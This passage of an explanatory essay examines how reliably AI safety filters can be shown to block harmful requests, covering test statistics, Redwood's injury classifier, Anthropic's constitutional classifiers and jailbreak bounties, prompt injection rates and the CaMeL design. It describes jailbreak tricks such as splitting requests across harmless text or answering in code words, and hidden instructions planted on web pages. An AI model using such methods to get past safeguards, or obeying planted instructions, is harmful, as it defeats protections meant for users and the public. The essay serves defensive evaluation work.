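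An AI company would have trouble justifying the 80%. Without an engineering model of the filter, it would have to base most of its prior confidence on how earlier filters performed. It would then be skipping thousands of tests because of the kind of record that Littlewood and Strigini found to be very weak evidence.

### When many tests are really a few

Chemists are unlikely to write all 29,956 messages the company needs. Suppose they write 300 and a language model rewords each one 100 times, giving 30,000 messages. If the filter detects one version of a request, it will probably detect the other 99. The results are therefore not independent, so the zero-failure formula does not apply to the full count.

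Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be as informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of versions of each request and r is the correlation between the results of two versions. If r is 0, all 30,000 tests count. If r is 1, so that the filter always treats the versions alike, only 300 count, and the company can claim 99% instead of 99.99%. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number to about 2,750, slightly too few to claim 99.9%. The correction is approximate, and a company that has seen no failures cannot estimate r from its results.

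Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, which tested three language models on a real task in chemical safety. The models extracted hazard statements from images of official web pages on nine substances, such as acetone and nicotine. Each model processed each substance ten times, which left 267 results after three calls that failed for technical reasons were excluded. The researchers put the effective sample size between 9 and 267.

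The failures in their experiment were clustered by substance. The weakest model failed 30 of its 70 runs on substances with several hazard statements, ten on each of three substances. Repeating the runs showed that the model was consistent but gave little information about how it would handle a tenth substance. The best model made no mistakes. Tunctürk and colleagues put its failure probability between 0.05% and 3.6% when they treated every call as a separate test. When they counted by substance, the upper end rose to 33.5%, so the perfect record is only weak evidence of a low failure rate.

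Salako and Zhao built doubt about whether tests are independent into the conservative Bayesian method. They found, surprisingly, that in certain scenarios an assessor should have less confidence after a test without any failures than after one with a few. The reason seems to be that software whose failures come in long bursts can also have long quiet periods, so a test without failures may just mean that no burst has started, whereas an isolated failure followed by a success is evidence against bursts. They also found that an assessor needs a certain confidence before testing begins. If it is too low, favourable results will eventually make the assessor less confident that the system is reliable enough. In general, though, each failure still greatly increases the amount of further testing required.

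### Errors in grading

Someone or something also has to judge whether each test succeeded. This is fairly easy for the filter, because a log records whether it stopped the message. It is harder if the company also tests the chatbot behind the filter and wants no more than one answer in 10,000 to contain usable instructions. A chemist can't read 30,000 answers in a reasonable time, so the company will want another AI model to grade them.

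Suppose this grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. In 29,956 tests it will flag about 30 harmless answers, so even a perfect chatbot will fail. The company can correct these errors by having a chemist recheck the flagged answers.

Overlooked failures are more dangerous. Imagine a chatbot that gives usable instructions once in 1,000 requests, ten times more often than the target allows, and a grader that marks every answer as harmless. The grader would be 99.9% accurate, yet any chatbot would pass its test. The company needs to know what share of real failures the grader catches, because overall accuracy can't show that a grader is good enough. If it catches half, the company has to run twice as many tests, about 60,000. The share could easily be low if the grader and the chatbot are similar models, because the grader may also miss a disguised answer that the chatbot failed to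 recognise as dangerous.

The company can measure the share of dangerous answers that the grader misses by planting answers that chemists know to be dangerous. According to the table above, if the grader catches 299 out of 299 planted answers, the company can say with 95% confidence that the grader misses no more than one in 100. The planted answers have to resemble the failures that the chatbot would produce, which nobody may have seen yet.

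A correct count of failures can also mislead if the records aren't detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined this for a monitor that checks a self-driving car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers, so it is right 99.99% of the time. But if only 20 of the 50,000 situations were dangerous, it missed one danger in ten. Salako and Muhammad found that when records don't distinguish the types of failure, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to be conservative.

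Some of the monitor's decisions are also hard to grade. If it brakes and there is no crash, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are credible enough and don't model errors in them.

### The mix of requests

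Even with independent tests and perfect grading, the measured rate holds only for the operational profile the company tested, as with the requests disguised as fiction. A company can easily get the profile wrong without noticing. Suppose some requests are short messages and the rest are long messages with the request buried in a pasted article. The filter misses one short message in 20,000 and one long message in 20. Its overall failure rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by how common each kind of message is.

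| | Share of short messages | Share of long messages | Overall failure rate | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.999 × 0.00005 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| Real use | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.00005 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 99% |

The filter is the same in both rows, but it fails 100 times as often in real use. The company would expect one poisoning a year instead of one a century. It might not notice the weakness during testing, because a test of 30,000 messages in these proportions contains only 30 long ones, and the filter has about a 21% chance of stopping them all.

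Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. The company can't learn the real mix of requests from its logs of stopped messages, because these contain only the requests that the filter recognised. If long messages were 20% of the attempts, and the filter caught only one in ten of them but nearly all the others, they would make up about 2% of the messages it stopped. The forms of attack that the filter handles worst would be the most underrepresented. An attacker who learns about the weakness can also change the mix on purpose.

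Tunctürk and colleagues had no usage log, so they assumed that substances with a single hazard statement would make up 20% of demands. To test how much this assumption mattered, they let the share vary between 5% and 35%, which widened the range of failure probabilities for a system of three models from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Reporting a range is more honest than picking one mix, but it only covers mixes of the kinds of demand that someone thought to include.

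A company that doesn't trust its estimate of the mix can require the filter to meet the target separately for each form of message. The result then holds for any mix of the forms it tested. But each form needs its own 29,956 tests, so ten forms would need almost 300,000, about as many as a five-nines target for a single form.

### Which targets direct testing can support

For a narrow task, the main limit on testing is the supply of realistic, distinct messages rather than machine time. At ten messages a second, the filter could complete the tests for a 99.999% target in about eight hours and for 99.9999% in three and a half days. But if a chemist needs five minutes to write and check each message, a 99.9% target requires 250 hours of work and a 99.99% target about 2,500, which a large company can afford. A 99.9999% target would require 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, and the 99.99999%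 that the filter needed under the least favourable assumptions would take ten times as long.

Direct testing can support a target of three or four nines for a narrow task, provided that the company has tested the forms that real requests take and checked its grading. Five nines may be possible where a computer can generate varied tests and grade them exactly, such as when the correct answer is a number. Claims of higher reliability need other evidence, such as an analysis of the design, and that evidence is weak for present AI models. Other industries have set similar limits. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for British nuclear power did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which is also the filter's target. The international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but,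 as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports, also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't need such high reliability. Licence checks at chemical suppliers would reduce the reliability needed from the filter. With one fewer nine in the reliability target, a chemist could prepare the required 2,995 test messages in a couple of months.

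## AI filters trained to block almost all of one class of harm

Two research groups have built filters much like the company's and published the filters' failure rates. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on a filter meant to keep injuries out of computer-written stories. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since built several to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Redwood's filter reached about three nines on ordinary text. Neither group has shown four nines against people trying to get past its filters.

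### An injury filter for fan fiction

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three sentences from a fan fiction story and had it write a fourth. The goal was to avoid any sentence in which a character was injured. A second model, called a classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence contained an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the language model wrote another. The researchers treated an injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe that a future AI system must never cause.

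The researchers chose such a small task because people without special training can recognise an injury and fairly small models can learn to. But nobody can write a program that reliably checks a story for injuries, so they had to pay people to judge, as developers probably will for real catastrophes. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told the podcast host Filan that they chose a task without an automatic checker because researchers who have one may be tempted to use it far more often than they could in reality. Under the judges' fairly precise rules, an injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. When judges were unsure, the researchers trained the classifier to treat the sentence as describing an injury.

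The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples from the stories. They then used adversarial training, which means looking for inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. In the first of three rounds, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries by hand and submitted those that the classifier rated less than 5% likely to contain an injury. Next, GPT-3, a much larger language model, reworded these examples, and people checked whether the new versions still contained an injury. In the last round, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's estimate and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three rounds produced almost 19,000 training examples. These replaced an equal number of ordinary examples, so that later classifiers could not improve merely by training on more text.

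The threshold mattered more than the extra training. The researchers wanted it as low as possible without making the stories worse, so they had people compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. They settled on about 0.2%, so the system discarded every sentence with an estimated chance of describing an injury above one in 500. The final version rejected about a quarter of all harmless sentences, but people still preferred its output 49.4% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality. Rejecting a harmless sentence matters little here because the model can write another.

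To measure the failure rate, the researchers had people label 100,033 new sentences, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The final classifier missed two of these, a block rate of 99.92%, and so did the first classifier, which had no adversarial training. With so few misses, the true block rate could plausibly be anywhere between 99.7% and 99.99%, so the test could not have detected a modest improvement. To show a block rate of at least 99.99% with the zero-failure formula, the researchers would have needed 29,956 sentences with injuries, which at the same frequency would have meant labeling about 1.2 million sentences.

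The result looks better when counted per sentence. Of the roughly 73,700 sentences the filter let through, about one in 37,000 contained an injury. That is better than four nines (99.99%), but partly because 97.6% of the unfiltered sentences were already harmless.

### How the injury filter held up against attackers

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. The final version caught most of the examples that contractors had found against earlier versions. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to find a sentence that got past the first classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes, which is still little time for a serious attacker.

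After the paper came out, Ziegler judged the project more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted under his username (dmz, 2022). He wrote that the team "fell well short" of its aim, a system that never described an injury as far as anyone could tell, and that its first announcement had been too positive. A colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to write a sentence that plainly described a character's violent death but that the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Further analysis confirmed that the results depended heavily on the threshold. With a 50% threshold, the classifier would have let through more than 99% of a held-out set of attack examples, most of which contained injuries.

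dmz suggested several reasons. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as they could, so they wrote borderline cases, such as hints at something that had happened the day before, and the classifier got little practice with blatant injuries. The team also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, which let them repeat the same tricks. He suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attack examples, without becoming much better at recognising injuries. He did not think that the project had shown adversarial training to be a failure, because the team might have got better results with better choices.

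The task was also broader than it looked. The rule fits into one sentence, but a classifier applying it has to understand every way a story can convey an injury, and Redwood's small model often didn't. dmz proposed counting only injuries that the text describes vividly, so that only a model capable of writing such a description could fail. One reader of the post reported that GPT-3 recognised the blatant example when told to work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted a different model, and that the relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 itself. The nerve agent filter has the same difficulty, because its class of harm is easy to name but people can ask for the instructions in many ways.

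### Anthropic's written rules and synthetic examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had much more capable models to work with. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, they aimed to stop universal jailbreaks rather than achieve a perfect record, because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed and correct answers to many questions. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They present the model only as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because it breaks that assumption and lets the attacker succeed at nearly every step.

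Each of their filters starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines. Without the allowed part, the filter would block far more harmless questions. A language model without the usual training to avoid harm then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and reword these examples or add known jailbreak techniques, and a language model generates further attacks. The filters are trained on all of these examples and a collection of harmless text. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the constitution and generate new examples with the same system.

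The first version had one classifier for questions and another for answers. The answer classifier updated its estimate after every token (a word or part of a word) and stopped the answer when the estimate passed a threshold.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single method to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from a model guarded by a classifier. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One appeared to, but the researchers found that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the output. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by getting very long answers or by rewording the questions so heavily that they sounded innocent.

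But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The researchers then built a practical version for chemical weapons. It refused an additional 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. In automated tests, the chatbot with classifiers blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds the classifiers had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. The paid attackers had not targeted this version.

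In another of the paper's results, 0.5% of a sample of the attackers' prompts succeeded against the prototype. The same prompts succeeded only about 14% of the time against the chatbot without classifiers, probably because attackers had watered down their questions. The classifiers therefore stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked (1 − 0.5/14), which is between one and two nines. The overall block rate of 99.5% is higher because it includes prompts that would have failed anyway. Attackers designed these prompts to beat this system, so the filter would presumably do better on plain requests.

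### Reading the question and the answer together

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described two weaknesses of this design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through a long harmless text and have the chatbot put them together, so that the question classifier would not flag it. They could also have the chatbot answer in code words, which look harmless to a classifier that receives only the answer. Such tricks reduce the chatbot's abilities. On a set of difficult science questions, one lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another to 49%. The gap between these two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a trick that reduces the chatbot's abilities less.

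Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question while the chatbot is still writing. It takes about 50% more computing power than the older pair, so they put a classifier about a third its size in front of it. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the larger one, which decides whether to refuse. The small classifier can therefore have a very low threshold without annoying users, but an attack it misses never reaches the larger one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a first stage that needs little computing power, but that one picks out subjects such as biology, while theirs looks for attempted attacks.

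In the final system, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. A language model computes many intermediate values, called activations, as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The chatbot already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

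A probe is harder to train for this than it sounds, because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. The researchers first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't stop an answer. They then weight the probe's error at each position t in the text by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score at that position, the sum covers all positions s, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The probe can give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, even if the answer later becomes harmful. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange brings a severe penalty, because in real use that score could stop the answer.

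The final system sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier and combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45. In an experiment on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with attackers, a combination of this kind let through fewer attacks than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best weights on the same exchanges they used for the test, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

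### Whether the newer filters are more robust

Anthropic again paid people to attack each system, this time with eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when one method got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table adds 95% intervals to their figures. We calculated these intervals from the Poisson distribution, which describes how much counts of rare, independent events vary by chance.

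| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 | 0.050% |

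The exchange classifier's rate is about half the older system's, but its interval contains the older system's entire interval. If the two were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still show an advantage at least this large by chance about one time in four. For the final system, the figure is about one in seven. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were only as robust as the older system, they would show an advantage at least this large by chance about 4.5% of the time. So there is some evidence that the newer designs are more robust, but very little about which is best.

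The conditions also changed between the tests. The older classifiers were tested on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier on Claude Opus 4, though the researchers doubt that the change of model made much difference. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions to practise on and raised the top reward to $35,000.

None of these rates is a block rate. Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 queries doesn't show that the filters are more than 99.999% reliable, because most of the queries were steps in the search for a method, and an attacker who has found a method can use it again.

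The search for universal jailbreaks shows more clearly how much effort attacks took. Four vulnerabilities in the older system let participants get answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. One vulnerability in the exchange classifier did the same and took 100 hours to find. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme can therefore miss universal jailbreaks that more skilled attackers would find.

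Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without getting answers to all eight questions at half the usual detail. If each hour were an independent test, the zero-failure formula would put the rate below one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of work, with 95% confidence. Ten people working full time would reach 580 hours in about a week and a half, so the result is much less reassuring about an organised group than about a lone novice.

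### The cost of false refusals

During a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, the final system processed real traffic without its decisions affecting users, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported. But their own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system's clearest advantage is that it costs about one fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier.

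If one exchange in a million is an attack, a filter that flags 0.05% of exchanges produces about 500 flags per attack, nearly all of them on harmless exchanges. The prototype, which flagged 44%, would have produced 440,000 per attack. At that ratio, the 1,000 serious attempts the company expects each year would imply a billion exchanges and, at the 0.05% rate, half a million refusals.

A filter whose flags are wrong 499 times out of 500 can still be acceptable if it only refuses to answer. If the company also closed the account after every flag, it would ban 499 innocent customers for each attacker. If an employee spent one minute checking each flag, finding one attack would take more than eight hours. Redwood could accept rejecting a quarter of all harmless sentences because its system wrote replacements and the reader never noticed, but chatbot users notice when their harmless questions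 are refused.

These refusals affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If chemistry questions made up 1% of exchanges and received all the false refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the chatbot wrongly refused one chemistry question in 20.

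A developer can usually raise the block rate by lowering the threshold, but the filter then refuses more harmless requests. Suppose a lower threshold raises the block rate from 95% to 99% and the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0.05% to 0.38%. In a million exchanges that include one attack, the filter refuses 3,300 more harmless requests and stops 0.04 more attacks on average, which is 82,500 more refusals for each additional attack stopped. If one successful attack in ten leads to a poisoning, as the company assumed, the filter refuses 825,000 more harmless requests for each additional poisoning it prevents. Many people would accept that for a nerve agent, though probably not for a less serious harm.

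The next improvement in reliability takes more refusals for each attack stopped. Going from 99% to 99.9% stops only another 0.009 attacks per million exchanges, so if it also adds 3,300 refusals per million, that is about 367,000 refusals for each additional attack stopped. To reach 99.99% with a tolerable number of refusals, the company would need a classifier that is much better at telling attacks from chemistry homework, because lowering the threshold blocks more of both.

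## Why an attacker changes what a block rate means

If a reactor's emergency pump fails to start once in 10,000 demands, nobody chooses the demand on which it fails. People who want nerve agent instructions can choose what they send to the company's filter. The measured block rate comes from an average over the test messages:

average failure rate = Σ q(x) × f(x)

Here q(x) is the share of demands that consist of message x, and f(x) is the chance that the filter lets x through. An attacker ignores the shares and searches for a message with a high f(x). If a filter gives the same message the same score every time, f(x) is either 0 or 1. If such a filter misses a message once, it misses it every time, so the block rate is zero for anyone who knows that message and sends it.

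Tests of prompt injection show how uneven f(x) can be. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them as if they came from its user. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's account of how it tested the model, gives results for 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. An automated attacker had 200 tries at each scenario and succeeded in 0.54% of all tries. These successes, about 15 in total, all came from one scenario, so the success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

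### Repeated tries

An attacker who doesn't know where the weak spot is can keep trying. If each try has a chance p of getting past the filter and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Block rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
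| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

Each extra nine in the block rate means the attacker needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. How much that helps depends on how long each try takes. A person sending one message a minute needs about four working weeks to make 10,000 tries, while a program sending ten a second needs about 17 minutes.

The company derived its 99.99% target from 1,000 serious attempts a year, assuming that the filter would judge each attempt once. If each attempt consists of 100 different messages, 1% of attempts will get through, and the company should expect about one poisoning a year instead of one a century. To get back to one a century, the company would need a filter that misses only one message in a million, a rate too low to confirm by testing.

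### Why real tries are not independent

In benchmark tests, repeated tries often succeed less than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on that model worked 4.7% of the time in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The formula gives 38% for 10 tries and 99% for 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. On coding tasks with Opus 5, the automated attacker succeeded in 0.56% of its tries, again with 200 per scenario. Independent tries at that rate would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 13. A failed try suggests that the scenario is a hard one, so the next try at it is also more likely to fail.

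Attackers can also do much better than the formula predicts, because they learn from refusals. Someone guessing at random may need 10,000 tries to open a four-digit lock, but if the lock clicks at each correct digit, 40 tries are enough. Anthropic warns that testing a model against a fixed collection of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since the model may resist all of them and still be vulnerable to new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second*, discussed by the software developer Simon Willison in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), reports that attacks adapted to 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

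Once somebody has a working method, p no longer applies to the next try. The attacker can reuse the method for a whole list of questions, as with the universal jailbreaks that Anthropic paid people to look for, and can share it. Some methods also work on several companies' models. Gray Swan and its partners collected attacks in a competition for its newest prompt injection benchmark, and Anthropic's test used 1,130 that transferred well between models. If one of the 1,000 people who want nerve agent instructions publishes a working message, the others no longer need to find their own.

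### Success after several tries

Some developers now report how often attackers succeed within a given number of tries. On the newest Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with one try and a 2.0% chance within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic published this comparison and tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

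Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who adapt. The table gives results with extended thinking on. The safeguards in the last column are probes that check incoming material for hidden instructions. For the browser tests, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and Anthropic calls this combination auto mode.

| Type of work | Tries per scenario | Successful tries, Opus 4.8 | Successful tries, Opus 5 | Scenarios broken, Opus 5 | Scenarios broken with safeguards, Opus 5 |
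|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor everywhere, but a result for one type of work can't be assumed to hold for another. VentureBeat reported an extreme case from the system card for the older Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. With a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker had succeeded at least once by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. Yet Willison reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that 6,000 attempts failed when Fernando Irarrázaval challenged the public to extract secrets from his email assistant, which ran on the same model.

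The zero in the browser tests is encouraging but covers only 129 scenarios. By the zero-failure formula, we can be 95% confident that attackers could break no more than 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic was confident enough to make auto mode the default for most users of Claude Code, its coding tool, in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Cat Wu had said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed to have found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). The attack begins with what looks like an ordinary research task. Collab365 cautions in *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits* that the 80% comes from a small sample and that it had not confirmed the figure independently. Even if the true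 rate is half as high, one person who chose his input carefully found a weakness that the average did not reveal.

This has not changed much with newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small Haiku 5.5 largely matched the bigger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use.

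### Time to break and time to repair

For jailbreaks, the time an expert needs to find the first universal one is more useful than a block rate, because it includes the whole search. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives this time for two systems released six months apart. An AISI expert got answers to forbidden biology questions from the first system after 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

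The improvement is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) put the time at five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's red team, which Davies leads, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into safeguards.

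The number of hours attackers need also depends on their tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, attackers will need fewer hours even if no filter gets worse.

A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the chatbot less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss with science questions that had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4 kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under one of their two attacks and about half under the other. The universal jailbreaks that AISI found were more dangerous, because the jailbroken model's answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

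The harm also depends on how long a method keeps working. Suppose that attackers need F days on average to find a new universal jailbreak after the company has repaired the last one, that everyone who wants the new method gets it immediately, and that the next repair takes R days. The share of the time during which the filter is open to attack is then

R / (F + R)

If F is 30 and R is 3, the filter is open 9% of the time, so about 9% of attempts will succeed even if it stops everything else. To reduce this to the one in 10,000 that the target allows, the company would have to finish each repair in about four minutes or make each new jailbreak take about 82 years to find. These figures assume that everyone gets each new method immediately, which is too pessimistic, but halving the repair time still helps as much as doubling the attackers' search time. AISI attributes some of the recent progress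 to efforts to find and rapidly fix universal jailbreaks, but gives no repair times. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can't repair the copies that people already have.

### The dispute over 99%

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* criticises products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, calling this "very much a failing grade" in web application security. The same objection applies to 99%, since an attacker with 100 independent tries then has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A 99% filter also looks poor compared with how web programmers prevent SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a form. Instead of guessing which entries are malicious, they send the command and the entry to the database separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command.

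The case for such a filter is that it makes attacks slow and visible. Suppose the company closes an account after five blocked messages. With a 99% block rate, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding with each account and needs 20 accounts on average. With a 99.99% block rate, the average is 2,000. If each account requires an identity check, most attackers will give up, and the blocked messages may help the company identify the rest. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, which let the attacker practise on the exact scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated tries make them easier to notice.

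AISI adds that safeguards don't have to work forever. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability will eventually become available in models without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give governments and companies an "adaptation buffer" to prepare.

Bans can also affect legitimate users. If the filter wrongly blocks one in 20 of a chemistry student's questions, the student will reach five blocked messages after about 100 questions. The company would need a person to review such cases before closing accounts.

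I think both sides are right about different attacks. A person who asks a chatbot for nerve agent instructions needs an account, which the company can close. Someone who wants to hijack AI agents can put hidden instructions on a public web page and wait. Anthropic notes that one such text can compromise any agent that processes it. If a million agents read the page and the instructions work on 0.2% of them, the attacker succeeds 2,000 times without trying again. Failed attempts can also cost the defender more than the attacker. Irarrázaval's challenge cost him $500 in computing, and the flood of emails got his Google account suspended.

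A 99% block rate can therefore be useful against attackers who have to reveal themselves with each attempt, but it is much too low for an agent that reads public web pages and can spend its user's money. After Anthropic improved its safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.5 in the browser still succeeded 1.4% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* called a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

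### Removing a class of attack by design

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies the remedy for SQL injection to AI agents. One language model reads the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A second model reads the untrusted material, but it can't use tools and can only return pieces of information, such as a date or an amount, to the program. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from. Before every action, such as sending an email, it checks whether the security policy allows the action to use information from those sources.

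Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice in their inbox and pay it. The first model writes a program that searches for the invoice, gets the amount and account number from the second model, and makes the payment. One of the emails might contain a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, but the program has no step that forwards emails, and the email can't add one. This protection works even if neither model recognises the instruction as malicious, so rewording it or trying 10,000 times doesn't help the attacker.

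The attacker can still lie, for example by sending a forged invoice with their own account number. The program may pay it unless the policy forbids payments to account numbers that come from emails or requires the user to confirm them. The guarantee therefore depends on how good the policy is, and if it requires confirmation too often, users will learn to click yes without reading. CaMeL also can't keep a false claim in an email out of a summary, because the user asked for a summary of the emails' contents.

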